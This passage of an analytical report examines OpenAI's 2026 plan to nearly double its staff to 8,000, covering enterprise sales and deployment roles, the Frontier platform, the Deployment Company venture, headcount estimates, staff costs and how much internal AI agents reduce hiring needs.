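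OpenAI may already have been growing this fast. Fortune reported a headcount of 3,200 in December, and the FT reported 4,500 in March. If both figures were current, OpenAI had added a net 400 or more people a month over the winter. Reaching 8,000 by the end of 2026 would take about 375 a month, so the plan would have continued the existing pace. The December figure may have been out of date when Fortune printed it, in which case the earlier growth was slower. But if it was roughly right, rapid hiring started before the March meeting, and the turn towards business customers can explain what the later recruits were hired to do but not the pace of hiring.

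### Evans's criticism and the reply to it

The technology analyst Benedict Evans thought the constant changes pointed to a deeper problem. In a newsletter of 22 March, under the heading "OpenAI re-re-refocuses", Evans (2026) wrote that it was still unclear what OpenAI's competitive advantage could be. On this view, the side projects were experiments in finding a more durable advantage than a model that rivals can match, and cutting them reduced OpenAI's chances of finding one.

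Evans makes the longer argument in *How will OpenAI compete?*. About half a dozen organisations make models of roughly equal ability and overtake each other every few weeks. OpenAI's product doesn't become more useful to each customer as more people use it, so it lacks the network effect that Windows had when developers wrote programs for it. OpenAI has 800 to 900 million users, but only 5 per cent pay, and 80 per cent sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. A company in this position can try to execute better than everyone else, but Evans says that is "not a strategy".

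OpenAI faces the same difficulty in coding. Kharazian, Ramp's economist, judged Codex and Claude Code roughly comparable by March, and customers who can switch between two similar products will bargain over price. If Evans is right, OpenAI's new sales and support staff are partly a substitute for a better product. They could help OpenAI win contracts, but Anthropic can hire such people too.

Brockman gave the fullest reply from inside OpenAI when he told Kantrowitz in April that the company was choosing two applications, a personal assistant and an AI that carries out difficult tasks, rather than simply moving "from consumer to B2B" (sales to other businesses). It lacked the computing power for more. Sora had to go because its models belonged to "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT models behind ChatGPT and Codex, so OpenAI had to develop two technologies at once. Image generation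 stayed because it runs on the GPT technology. This is a consistent rule for deciding what to cut, and it answers the charge that OpenAI was merely reacting to one rival after another.

Brockman also gave an earlier date for the work on coding. OpenAI's models had done well in programming competitions, but the company had paid too little attention to the messy code that real businesses use. He said it got "very serious" about this around the middle of 2025 and had caught up by April 2026. An executive has an interest in making a late change look like a long-standing plan, but GPT-5.2's emphasis on coding is consistent with his account. In September, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* put to Brockman the criticism that OpenAI kept "veering back and forth". He answered that with so little computing power available, "you've got to focus",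 and conceded "some truth" in the view that OpenAI had been late to agents.

Anthropic's record is the best argument against Evans. Anthropic had no network effect either, and Evans wrote that hardly any consumers had heard of it. Yet it appears to have overtaken OpenAI in business revenue by making fewer products and concentrating on coding. This suggests that focus can be a large advantage even when rivals have similar models, and that OpenAI had good reason to copy that focus. It doesn't show that such a lead lasts, which was Evans's main concern, and a rival could take Anthropic's customers in the same way.

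Evans's newsletter also supports the possibility that OpenAI would have needed more people to serve businesses whoever its rivals were. Evans wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were both signing up consulting firms because they had realised that "grass-roots enterprise software adoption almost never works". That claim is too sweeping for the smaller firms where engineers brought in Claude themselves, but more plausible for very large companies.

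## What the new staff do to win and keep business customers

OpenAI was hiring salespeople and technical ambassadors to help large businesses start using its products. A ten-person company can start using Codex or Claude Code in an afternoon, but a bank or insurer with thousands of employees may need months, because its data sits in old systems and its security department has to approve every connection.

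### From the first meeting to metered revenue

The insurer in this example is imaginary, and so are its numbers. The steps and roles come from OpenAI's job advertisements and announcements.

Suppose an insurer with 10,000 employees wants to use AI but hasn't chosen a project. An account director, one of OpenAI's senior salespeople, looks for a problem the insurer would pay to solve. According to OpenAI's *Account Director, Large Enterprise*, the job includes approaching companies that have not yet defined a project or set aside a budget, and applicants need at least 14 years' experience selling complex software. The account director has to win over the insurer's executives, technical staff and purchasing department. A solutions engineer, whose role is described in OpenAI's *Solutions Engineer, Pre-Sales*, advises the insurer on its AI strategy before it buys. Together they settle on an agent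 that will read simple claims, check them against the policy, draft decisions and pass anything doubtful to a person.

After an insurer signs a contract, the AI agent still has no access to its claims, policies and letters, which are in three separate databases. A forward-deployed engineer, who works inside the customer's organisation, writes the software that connects these databases to the model. OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Engineer*, an advertisement for a post in London, makes the engineer responsible for everything from defining the work to running the finished system, with up to half the time spent travelling.

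The insurer's security staff then decide what the agent may do. They might let it read but not copy medical reports, and let it approve payments of up to $500. They also want a record of its actions. The forward-deployed engineer sets up these limits with them, using controls that OpenAI's product engineers built.

Before the agent handles real claims, the engineer tests it on 1,000 old ones whose correct outcomes the insurer knows, corrects the errors and tests it again. The Spanish bank BBVA had similar help with a tool for analysing credit risk, according to 赵 in *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report from July 2026. BBVA's own team had already spent months on the tool when an OpenAI engineer showed them how to rebuild it with extra agents that check the others' work. Its accuracy rose from under 60 per cent to 80 per cent, which still leaves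 one case in five wrong. BBVA is a partner in OpenAI's services venture, so it has an interest in the project looking successful.

The insurer's 400 claims handlers also have to learn when to trust the agent and when to overrule it. An AI deployment manager trains them and briefs executives separately. OpenAI's *AI Deployment Manager* makes the manager responsible for whether customers' employees keep using the products after training ends.

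OpenAI still earns very little at this point. If the agent handles 200 claims each working day and each one costs the insurer $1 in metered charges, OpenAI receives about $50,000 a year, roughly a quarter of the lowest base salary in the account director advertisement ($189,000). If the insurer extends the agent to 6,000 claims a day, OpenAI receives $1.5 million a year. OpenAI therefore gives account directors a target for "consumption revenue", which depends on how much customers use as well as on what they sign. OpenAI's *Sales Manager, Large Enterprise* advertisement describes the same approach to companies with 5,000 to 20,000 employees, which is to find a first use and then sell the customer more products.

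### The jobs OpenAI advertised

The AI deployment manager is the closest match to the "technical ambassador" role the FT described, because the manager helps customers get more from tools they have already bought. None of the 821 advertisements on OpenAI's careers page in November 2026 had the job title "technical ambassador". OpenAI's *AI Deployment Engineer* describes a similar but more technical job. The engineer advises a group of customers after the sale, helps them choose what to build and makes prototypes. A forward-deployed engineer works more closely with fewer customers and is responsible for delivering a working system.

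OpenAI also wanted specialists in coding, the field where Anthropic was strongest. OpenAI's job advertisement *Codex Deployment Engineer* describes a role running workshops for customers' programmers, building demonstrations and advising on security. By November OpenAI was advertising for an "Applied AI Engineer, Codex" in nine cities, including São Paulo and Tokyo.

Other recruits work on the product. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Codex Core Agents* role is on a team that improves the coding agent, including its speed, reliability and cost. Engineers in the *Software Engineer, Codex Enterprise* role build features for organisations rather than individual programmers, such as central administration and usage tracking by team. They also work with forward-deployed engineers to turn individual customers' needs into features for all customers.

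The November list gives a rough idea of how many recruits were meant to work with business customers. It had 45 advertisements for sales, eight for junior sales teams, 37 for forward-deployed engineering and 87 for Technical Success, the department that advises and trains customers. These 177 advertisements were about 22 per cent of the total, or a little over a quarter if government sales and customer support are included. Codex's own engineering team had 16 advertisements.

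If the same proportions applied to the 3,500 extra employees in the FT's report, about 770 to 950 of them would work directly with business customers. This estimate is rough, because one advertisement may cover several posts and the list shows jobs still open in November, not the people hired since March. Even so, it casts doubt on the idea that OpenAI was expanding mainly to have more staff work directly with Anthropic's customers. Many of the other advertisements were for researchers and product engineers, who may help to win such customers indirectly. But dozens were for work on chips and data centres, and OpenAI was also recruiting for advertising, robots and consumer devices.

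### Frontier and the consulting firms

OpenAI (2026) introduced Frontier, its platform for AI agents, on 5 February. Frontier would connect the insurer's separate databases so that every agent works from the same information. It would also give the agents somewhere to run code and use files, and measure how well they did the work. Each agent would have its own identity and permissions, much like an employee's account. HP, Intuit, Oracle, State Farm, Thermo Fisher and Uber were among the first customers.

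Frontier can also manage agents that a company has built itself or bought from another supplier. In principle, the insurer could keep agents that run on Claude and still pay OpenAI to manage them. This gives OpenAI a way to sell to companies where Anthropic is already established, though OpenAI would earn less than if the agents ran on its own models.

OpenAI argued at the launch that companies are held back by how they build and run agents, and that the obstacle "isn't model intelligence." It had an interest in this view, since it was selling a platform and the engineers to install it. But the BBVA case supports the claim, because the bank already had access to the models and still could not make its tool accurate enough. OpenAI also wants its engineers close to customers so they can learn where the models fail and tell its researchers.

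Recruitment for this work began before Frontier came out. Muppidi reported in *OpenAI Is Hiring Hundreds of AI Consultants to Boost Enterprise Sales* that OpenAI was adding hundreds of people to a technical consulting team, citing a person with knowledge of its plans. The hiring was therefore under way more than a month before Simo told staff to concentrate on coding and business customers, and before Ramp could have recorded OpenAI's steep fall in February. Muppidi wrote that the recruits could help OpenAI "beat back competition" from Anthropic, but attributed only the news of the hiring to the source. Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* (2026) similarly described Frontier as part of a push into business services while rivals were gaining customers.

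On 23 February OpenAI announced partnerships with four consulting firms to sell and install Frontier. *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (OpenAI, 2026) describes multi-year agreements under which each firm sets up a dedicated practice and trains staff, whom OpenAI then certifies. McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group advise executives on where to use agents and how to reorganise work around them. Accenture and Capgemini also handle the "messy business" of connecting systems (Fortune, 2026). At the insurer, McKinsey might persuade the board to change how it handles claims, and Capgemini might rebuild the databases, while OpenAI's engineers work on the agent.

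### The venture with private equity firms

Bloomberg's *OpenAI in Talks for $10 Billion Joint Venture With PE Firms* (2026), published on 16 March, the day of Simo's meeting with staff, described a proposed business that would help companies adopt OpenAI's software. Private equity firms, which buy companies with investors' money and try to make them more profitable, would put in about $4 billion. The proposed terms valued the business at about $10 billion before that investment, so the firms would own about 29 per cent (4 ÷ 14).

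The talks led to the OpenAI Deployment Company, which OpenAI (2026) launched on 11 May with more than $4 billion from 19 investment firms, consultancies and systems integrators, led by the private equity firm TPG. OpenAI kept majority ownership and control. The investors also bring potential customers, because they and the consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. A private equity firm that owns a manufacturer can introduce the manufacturer's managers to the Deployment Company and press them to cut costs. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity* (2026) says this is especially useful for reaching midsized companies that lack the expertise to install AI themselves. The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* describes the venture as extending the consulting alliance's strategy to private equity, and as the more aggressive of the two.

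The Deployment Company follows a process much like the insurer's. The company's engineers look for the places where AI would be most valuable, then choose a few of them with the customer's managers. They build and test the systems inside the organisation and connect them to its data and controls.

To find staff quickly, OpenAI agreed to buy Tomoro, a London consulting firm with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches $4bn Deployment Company with TPG, Advent, Bain, and Brookfield* lists Mattel, Red Bull, Tesco and Virgin Atlantic among Tomoro's clients. In July the venture agreed to buy a second firm, Northslope, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models*. The deal brought the number of forward-deployed engineers into the hundreds, according to 赵. OpenAI was also lending the venture some of its in-house team of more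 than 100 people while the venture was still choosing its first customers.

It is not publicly known whether these people count towards the 8,000. OpenAI controls the venture and calls it a "standalone business unit", which is a reason to include them. But the FT's sources gave the target in March, when the venture was still being negotiated and had no employees. Staff on loan presumably remain on OpenAI's payroll, so the doubt is about the acquired engineers. Including them would change the total little, because Tomoro's 150 people are about 4 per cent of the planned increase.

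### Buying teams and recruiting sales managers

OpenAI was buying software companies as well as consultancies. Tetley noted that in the week before the FT's report, it announced plans to acquire Astral, which makes tools for Python programmers. Earlier in March it had agreed to buy Promptfoo, whose software tests AI agents for security problems before companies deploy them. Astral's expertise fits Codex, and Promptfoo's product addresses the first concern the insurer's security department would raise. Buying a company brings in engineers who already know the field and have worked together, which is faster than recruiting them one at a time. But it adds few people, and OpenAI would have to buy more than 20 firms of Tomoro's size to gain 3,500.

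OpenAI hired the managers of its business sales mostly from established suppliers of business software and computing. *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists Denise Dresser, formerly chief executive of the messaging company Slack, who became head of revenue; Colin Fleming of ServiceNow, who took over marketing to businesses; and the head of Google Cloud's worldwide partner programmes. The other two people on the list were hired for other work. Ruoming Pang came from Meta to work on AI models, and Peter Steinberger, who created the personal agent OpenClaw, wanted to build "an agent that even my mum can use".

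Dresser held the post for less than a year. In August OpenAI gave it to Dali Rajic, president of the security company Wiz, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Hires New Chief Revenue Officer After Less Than a Year* (2026). Rajic's first major appointment was Brian McCarthy, who left SpaceX to run worldwide sales, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires Brian McCarthy from SpaceX as its VP of worldwide sales*. OpenAI also hired several executives from Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services to manage sales through other companies, according to Haranas (2026) in *5 Big OpenAI Partner Executive Hires From AWS And Google Cloud*.

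These are the appointments one would expect from any software company that had grown quickly through individual users and now wanted large contracts. They support the explanation that OpenAI would eventually have needed a proper business sales force, whoever its rivals were.

### Whether OpenAI was copying Anthropic

Anthropic was also building a services business. Axios reported on 4 May that it was pursuing a $1.5 billion venture with the private equity firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs to sell AI to companies, particularly those owned by private equity firms. OpenAI launched the Deployment Company a week later. The Next Web called it "part response to Anthropic", but OpenAI had been in advanced talks since at least the middle of March, so it cannot have been a response to that particular announcement. The Deployment Company had raised more than two and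 a half times as much as Anthropic's venture, and Goldman Sachs invested in both.

OpenAI had less of a lead with the consulting firms. Quinn noted that all four had already made deals with OpenAI's rivals, including Anthropic, Google and the French company Mistral. Constellation Research's *New tech, same enterprise playbook* pointed out that Anthropic had the same partners for Claude. The alliance therefore gave OpenAI no exclusive channel to customers, since its competitors could already use the same consultants.

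OpenAI and Anthropic both place engineers with customers, a practice The Next Web associates with Palantir, a data-analysis company that had already worked this way for years. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google turn to deployment engineers* (Liang, 2026) reports that all three companies were competing for such engineers by June. OpenAI followed Anthropic in concentrating on coding, but the two began placing engineers with customers at about the same time, and OpenAI put more money into it.

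### Whether more people would win customers

The consulting firms could do much of the work, which is one reason to doubt the plan. Accenture alone was equipping tens of thousands of its staff with ChatGPT Enterprise, far more people than OpenAI could hire. If these firms can install Frontier, OpenAI might need only a small team to train and certify their consultants.

OpenAI's best argument for hiring its own staff instead of relying on consultants is that the consultants also work for its competitors. A consultant who can install Claude just as easily has no particular reason to recommend OpenAI, while an OpenAI engineer does. OpenAI's engineers also know which models and features are coming, and can take a customer's problem straight to the researchers. Partnerships create some work inside OpenAI too, and its November job advertisements included directors for the McKinsey and PwC alliances.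 Still, partners can probably do much of the routine installation, which weakens the case for hiring thousands of people to do it.

This work is also hard to expand. Colin Jarvis, who runs OpenAI's in-house forward-deployed engineering, said that each customer usually gets one to five engineers and that projects last from a few months to several years, according to 赵. If 300 engineers worked in teams of three, they could serve 100 customers at once. That is about a twentieth of the businesses that the Deployment Company's partners sponsor, and a tiny fraction of the million or more that OpenAI says have adopted its products. Serving twice as many customers would take about twice as many engineers, whereas a software company normally expects sales to grow much faster than staff.

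OpenAI's answer is to reuse what the engineers build. OpenAI's *Platform Engineer, Forward Deployed Engineering (FDE)* describes a team that looks for patterns in work for individual customers and turns them into products. If the claims agent's connection to an insurance database becomes a standard part of Frontier, the next insurer will need less of an engineer's time. This is plausible for companies in the same industry with similar software. Reuse will save less time when a customer's systems are unusual, which is often why the customer needed an engineer.

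The objection that matters most for competition with Anthropic is that extra help does little to win over programmers who already prefer Claude Code. A few good engineers working on Codex itself might win over more of them than hundreds of trainers would. OpenAI was hiring such engineers too, but their work was the part of the plan least likely to require thousands of people.

However, programmers do not always make the final choice. At the imaginary insurer, the head of engineering may have to pick one coding agent for 2,000 developers, and will want to know who can see the company's code, how to limit spending and whom to call when something breaks. Codex's administration tools and the help of a deployment engineer could lead the head of engineering to choose Codex even if the developers slightly preferred Claude Code. OpenAI's staff therefore have the best chance of winning business from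 large organisations that choose centrally.

Anthropic's $1.5 billion services business supports OpenAI's view that large customers need help, because Anthropic would have had little reason to set it up if a popular product were enough to win them. But it also limits what OpenAI can gain from its new staff, since a large company that wants engineers on site can now get them from either supplier.

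## How fast OpenAI hired, what it cost, and the case for hiring fewer people

About eight weeks before the FT reported that OpenAI would nearly double its staff, Altman told software developers at a livestreamed event on 26 January 2026, "We are planning to dramatically slow down how quickly we grow" (Tarre, 2026, *Altman sets out OpenAI roadmap for future AI co-workers*). He explained that AI would let OpenAI do "so much more with fewer people".

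### Altman's promise to hire more slowly

Altman also wanted to avoid layoffs. Tangermann's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Is Slashing Its Hiring Pace* quotes him as saying that a company would face a "very uncomfortable conversation" with its staff if it hired "super aggressively" and then found that AI could do much of the work. He said OpenAI would therefore "hire more slowly but keep hiring".

Tangermann suspected that the real reason was money, since OpenAI was losing billions of dollars each quarter and planned to spend well over $1 trillion on data centres in the coming years. Altman did not mention this. Altman also had a commercial reason to make the promise. OpenAI sells AI partly on the idea that customers can do more with fewer people, and at the same event he warned that companies slow to adopt AI would lose to "a fully AI company", so it would have been awkward to say that OpenAI itself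 needed thousands more employees.

Three explanations could reconcile the March plan with this statement. OpenAI may have changed its mind. Altman may have meant slower growth in percentage terms, which would still allow thousands of hires. Or AI may have reduced the need for staff in some jobs, while OpenAI still needed many more people to sell and install its products.

A change of mind would matter most in judging Anthropic's influence. Between late January and late March, Ramp recorded its largest monthly fall in OpenAI's adoption rate, and Simo told staff to concentrate on coding and business customers. If OpenAI dropped a plan to slow down in those weeks, competition from Anthropic would be an obvious explanation.

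### The pace of growth

The Information's organisation charts of OpenAI listed "more than 3,000" employees on 26 November 2025 and "roughly 4,500" on 26 March 2026, a net gain of about 1,500 in four months, or 375 a month. To reach 8,000 by the end of December, OpenAI had to add 3,500 more in a little over nine months, or about 370 a month.

For comparison, Anthropic employed about 5,300 people on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). These figures are more reliable than OpenAI's because they come from the registration filing for Anthropic's public listing.

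| Company and period | Staff at start | Staff at end | Net gain per month | Monthly growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2025 to March 2026 | 3,000 | 4,500 | 375 | 10.7% |
| OpenAI's plan, March to December 2026 | 4,500 | 8,000 | 370 | 6.3% |
| Anthropic, December 2024 to September 2026 | 940 | 5,300 | 210 | 8.6% |

On these figures, OpenAI's hiring neither slowed after January nor sped up in March. Its growth rate fell from 10.7 to 6.3 per cent a month, but the rate falls at any company that adds the same number of people every month. A company growing at 6.3 per cent a month still doubles in less than a year, and few people would call that a dramatic slowdown. Altman also said that OpenAI would "hire more slowly", which refers to the number of hires rather than the growth rate.

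The FT's estimate of about 12 new people a day, which Business Chief repeats, is the planned increase divided by the number of days left in the year, including weekends. If one employee in ten leaves each year, OpenAI would also need to replace about 500 people by December. It would then have to hire 4,000 people in total over about 200 working days, or 20 a day.

All of this depends on two rounded numbers. "More than 3,000" could mean 3,400, in which case OpenAI had been adding only about 275 people a month. The November figure may also have been out of date when The Information published it. If OpenAI had already reached 3,000 by July 2025, it took eight months to add the next 1,500, and the March plan would have doubled that pace. That would make Altman's statement much harder to explain. Fortune's figure of 3,200 for December supports the faster winter growth, but it may be out of date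 too.

Muppidi's report that OpenAI was adding hundreds of technical consultants is further evidence against a sudden change of mind in March, because it came within about ten days of Altman's remarks. Either Altman's slowdown did not apply to that work or the company never implemented the slowdown.

Anthropic's growth also casts doubt on the view that OpenAI was hiring because it was losing customers. Anthropic was gaining customers, and its staff still grew faster in percentage terms than OpenAI planned to grow. Its much smaller starting base made high percentages easier to reach, but it added more than 4,000 people in 21 months. An AI company with rapidly rising demand seems to hire quickly whether it is ahead of its main rival or behind.

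### Whether 8,000 is in reach

There seems to be no reliable public figure for OpenAI's headcount in late 2026. The Information still gave "roughly 4,500" on 16 July. If that were accurate, OpenAI would not have grown in nearly four months, even though it was advertising hundreds of jobs. The Information more likely updated the names on its chart but not the total.

Firms that sell company data disagree about OpenAI's headcount by a factor of almost four. Unify's *How Many People Work at OpenAI?* (2026) gave 2,659 employees in April, but its list of locations has 5,012 in New York alone. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does OpenAI Foundation have?* gave 10,021 in June. It listed them under the non-profit foundation that owns a stake in OpenAI, and classed the foundation as a financial services company. Revelio's figure for 2023 was 2,811, nearly as many as The Information reported for November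 2025, so Revelio is probably counting people who do not work for OpenAI.

TrueUp, which tracks technology companies and their job openings, listed a more plausible 6,000 employees for OpenAI in about June 2026. If OpenAI had added 370 people a month since March, it would have had about 5,600 by the end of June. But TrueUp also listed a valuation of $852 billion and a valuation per employee of $100 million, which would imply about 8,500 employees.

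Whether OpenAI was hiring fast enough to reach 8,000 people depends on which headcount figure is right. If it had 6,000 at the end of June, it needed to add about 330 a month, fewer than it had been adding. If it had 4,500 in the middle of July, it needed more than 600 a month, well above any pace it is known to have managed. Anthropic's filing settled its own headcount, and OpenAI's may eventually do the same. OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft in June, according to 智东西's *OpenAI被曝ARR破2000亿，官宣首席营收官再换帅* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report.

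Job advertisements at least show that OpenAI was still recruiting. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, a page that tracks company job boards, counted 749 open positions on 21 August. OpenAI's careers page had 821 in November, so the company did not freeze hiring late in the year.

FirstIn also lists the ten OpenAI positions that had been open longest, all for researchers or engineers. The oldest, for a researcher on robustness and safety training, had been open for more than three years. FirstIn suggests that a job stays open when the standard is too high, the pay is wrong or candidates keep turning it down. A job may also stay open because OpenAI is using one advertisement to recruit several people over a long period. If the list reflects a shortage, OpenAI was having more trouble finding technical staff than salespeople, and sales and customer support would make up a larger share of its actual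 recruits than of its advertisements.

### The departures of 2026

OpenAI lost several of the executives who were supposed to lead the expansion. Dresser, who joined as its first chief revenue officer in December 2025, took on more responsibility in April 2026, when Brad Lightcap stepped down as chief operating officer to run "special projects". Both announced in the same week of August that they were leaving.

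Simo had already stepped back in July because of a chronic illness. *OpenAI人才流失潮在IPO前夕敲响“重大警钟”* (乐天, 2026) describes this as temporary leave in one place and as a departure in another. Four more executives had left in April, including Kevin Weil, who ran OpenAI's science work, and Kate Rouch, the head of marketing, who was recovering from cancer. Illness explains at least two of these changes, so not all of them reflect on OpenAI's strategy.

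By the middle of August, though, Dresser, Lightcap and Simo had all left or stepped back. Simo had told staff to concentrate on business customers, and Dresser and Lightcap had been responsible for much of the selling. A salesperson who joined in April could easily have had a new department head by September, with new targets and different customers. The founder of a small AI company told 乐天 that so many exits before a public listing were a serious warning sign. Investors were surprised that Dresser was leaving, but some attributed the turmoil to OpenAI's fast-moving culture.

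None of these accounts says that OpenAI replaced Dresser because it was losing customers to Anthropic. According to 智东西, the company said that Dresser's successor, Rajic, would build a sales organisation to support its global expansion. Business sales were growing quickly in July, so poor results are an unlikely reason for the change. The turnover may have made the new staff less effective, but it does not seem to have changed the plan to hire them.

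### What 3,500 more employees would cost

OpenAI has not published its staff costs, but Anthropic's filing allows a rough estimate. Anthropic spent $3.152 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026, including stock-based pay (the value of shares it gives to employees). That was almost six times the amount a year earlier, and Anthropic attributed most of the increase to $1.9 billion of additional stock-based pay.

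EconoTimes does not give Anthropic's average headcount for those six months. If headcount grew steadily from 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, the average would be between 3,200 and 4,100. Each employee would then have cost Anthropic between $1.6 million and $1.9 million a year. Stock accounted for at least $1.9 billion of the half-year total, so everything else, including salaries and bonuses, came to no more than about $1.25 billion, or roughly $700,000 per employee a year.

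The table applies these costs to 3,500 additional OpenAI employees, using $1.75 million per person with stock and $700,000 without it.

| | Including stock | Excluding stock (upper estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 3,500 people for a full year | $6.1 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 3,500 people joining evenly from March to December 2026 | $2.4 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Full-year cost as a share of $110 billion | 5.6% | 2.2% |

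These estimates are probably too high for OpenAI. They are based on the cost of Anthropic's staff, many of whom are highly paid researchers, while OpenAI was also hiring trainers and junior salespeople. The value of stock-based pay also depends on a company's share price. But the table's order of magnitude, a few billion dollars a year, is right.

OpenAI could afford that after February. On 27 February, it announced that Amazon would invest $50 billion and that the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment company SoftBank would invest $30 billion each. Amazon would start with $15 billion, and the other $35 billion depended on conditions, according to Capacity's *OpenAI secures $110bn funding round led by Amazon, Nvidia & Softbank* (2026). That left $75 billion without reported conditions, about 12 times the full annual cost of the new staff. Unify reports that OpenAI's fundraising for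 the year later reached $122 billion.

OpenAI said it needed "compute, distribution, and capital" to meet demand, and did not mention hiring. Compute means the chips and data centres that train and run its models. Alongside the investment, OpenAI secured five gigawatts of Nvidia computing capacity, three for running models and two for training them. Distribution could include salespeople, but it could also include Amazon, which was to offer software built on OpenAI's models through its cloud service.

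Staff are a small expense next to computing. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the same six months, nearly three times its personnel costs. If OpenAI spread $1 trillion of data-centre spending evenly over ten years, it would pay $100 billion a year, about 16 times the full cost of 3,500 more people. This counts against Tangermann's suggestion that OpenAI was slowing hiring because it was short of money. Hiring half as many people would have saved about $3 billion a year, more than half of it in stock, which a company can issue without spending cash.

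The new investment may still have influenced the plan. It arrived between Altman's January statement and the FT's report, and a company with $110 billion of new funding has less reason to be careful about its payroll. But OpenAI was probably negotiating investments of this size before 26 January, so Altman would have known the money might be coming when he promised to hire more slowly.

A few billion dollars is still a lot to earn back. Each new employee, at $1.75 million a year, would have to bring in or support that much revenue on top of the cost of running the models. The imaginary insurer's $1.5 million annual contract would not cover the cost of one employee.

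Revenue can quickly outgrow staff in this business. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million in the year to September 2025 to more than $6.6 million in the following year. OpenAI's annualised revenue of $25 billion in early 2026 was about $5.6 million for each of its 4,500 employees. With 8,000 employees, it would need about $53 billion a year to match Anthropic's figure. The comparison is loose because OpenAI's annualised revenue is an extrapolation, while Anthropic's figure covers a full year of sales. Revenue per employee is also a poor measure of how hard or how well people work, since most of the money comes from customers paying to use a model.

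### How much of OpenAI's work agents can do

If AI was reducing OpenAI's need for people, the effect should have appeared first in research, because OpenAI's researchers had access to its newest models and much of their work is writing and running code. The company published two detailed accounts of how its researchers used agents, in September and November 2026.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) is the later of the two. It estimates how often agents finished tasks without human help, grouping the tasks by how long a person would need. For tasks of two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The mix of tasks changed over the period, so part of the improvement may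 have come from researchers learning which jobs to give agents.

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs for signs of problems, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for customers. That code directly affects how fast and reliable OpenAI's products are for businesses, so OpenAI still needed engineers who could write it.

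A 46 per cent success rate does not mean that a team needs 46 per cent fewer people. Suppose a researcher gives agents ten tasks that would each take three hours. The agents finish between four and five of them, which saves about 14 hours. If the researcher needs half an hour to check each of the ten results, the net saving is about nine hours, a little under a quarter of a 40-hour week. The researcher still has to do the failed tasks and all the work that nobody would hand to an agent.

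Researchers valued agents more highly than this example suggests. OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would hypothetically trade for three months of access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40 per cent. If a team of six with agents is worth as much as a team of ten without them, each person does about 67 per cent more. Across the whole company, that gain would nearly match the planned 78 per cent increase in staff. This is the best argument for taking Altman's January statement seriously. However, nobody who answered had to give up a colleague, and three months is too short to show what a team loses when experienced people leave.

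Agents are also expensive. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). By October the median was $2,400 a day, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, which is close to the upper estimate for what an Anthropic employee costs apart from stock. The heaviest use was up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). OpenAI pays less than its list prices to run its own models, but the chips its agents use cannot serve customers at the same time. OpenAI was already short of computing power, as Brockman had said in April.

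So far, agents seem to have led to more research rather than fewer researchers. The number of experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, although OpenAI also had more computing power than in 2025. By then its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. People still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue, and more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to intervene at least once. As agents take over the easier work, the tasks they do badly become the main constraint on progress, and a company may want more people to do them.

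Use of agents grew outside research as well. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a paper by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that almost everyone at OpenAI used Codex. The median employee in a legal job generated 13 times as much text with AI in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median researcher more than 50 times as much. These figures measure how much text the models produced, and the amount of work done may not have grown in proportion. Most of the paper's authors work for OpenAI, which sells Codex.

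No comparable measurement exists for sales or deployment. Much of that work depends on meetings, trust and knowledge of a particular customer, so the savings there are probably smaller than in research. That would help explain how OpenAI could talk about needing fewer people while recruiting hundreds of technical consultants.

But some of the new customer jobs may not last, judging by a finding from OpenAI's research department. Several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents became good at solving these problems, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Requests in one of the main internal support channels also fell. Technical ambassadors give customers similar help. If agents can help OpenAI's own researchers this way, they may soon do the same for a bank's programmers, and OpenAI could face the uncomfortable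 conversation that Altman wanted to avoid.

The idea that AI reduced the need for staff in some jobs but not in others therefore fits the evidence better than a sudden reversal in March, but it explains only part of the plan. The FT's sources said that OpenAI would also hire more researchers and engineers, the people whose work its agents had changed most. Anthropic did the same. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. Even so, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, more than OpenAI had when the FT reported OpenAI's plan to expand.

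## What happened to OpenAI's business sales after March 2026

OpenAI's sales were disappointing in the spring of 2026, but its business revenue roughly doubled over the summer. That recovery came too soon for most of the people OpenAI hired after March to have caused it. Its total revenue stopped growing in October and November. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue between April and June and was still ahead at the end of the year.

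### Missed targets in the spring

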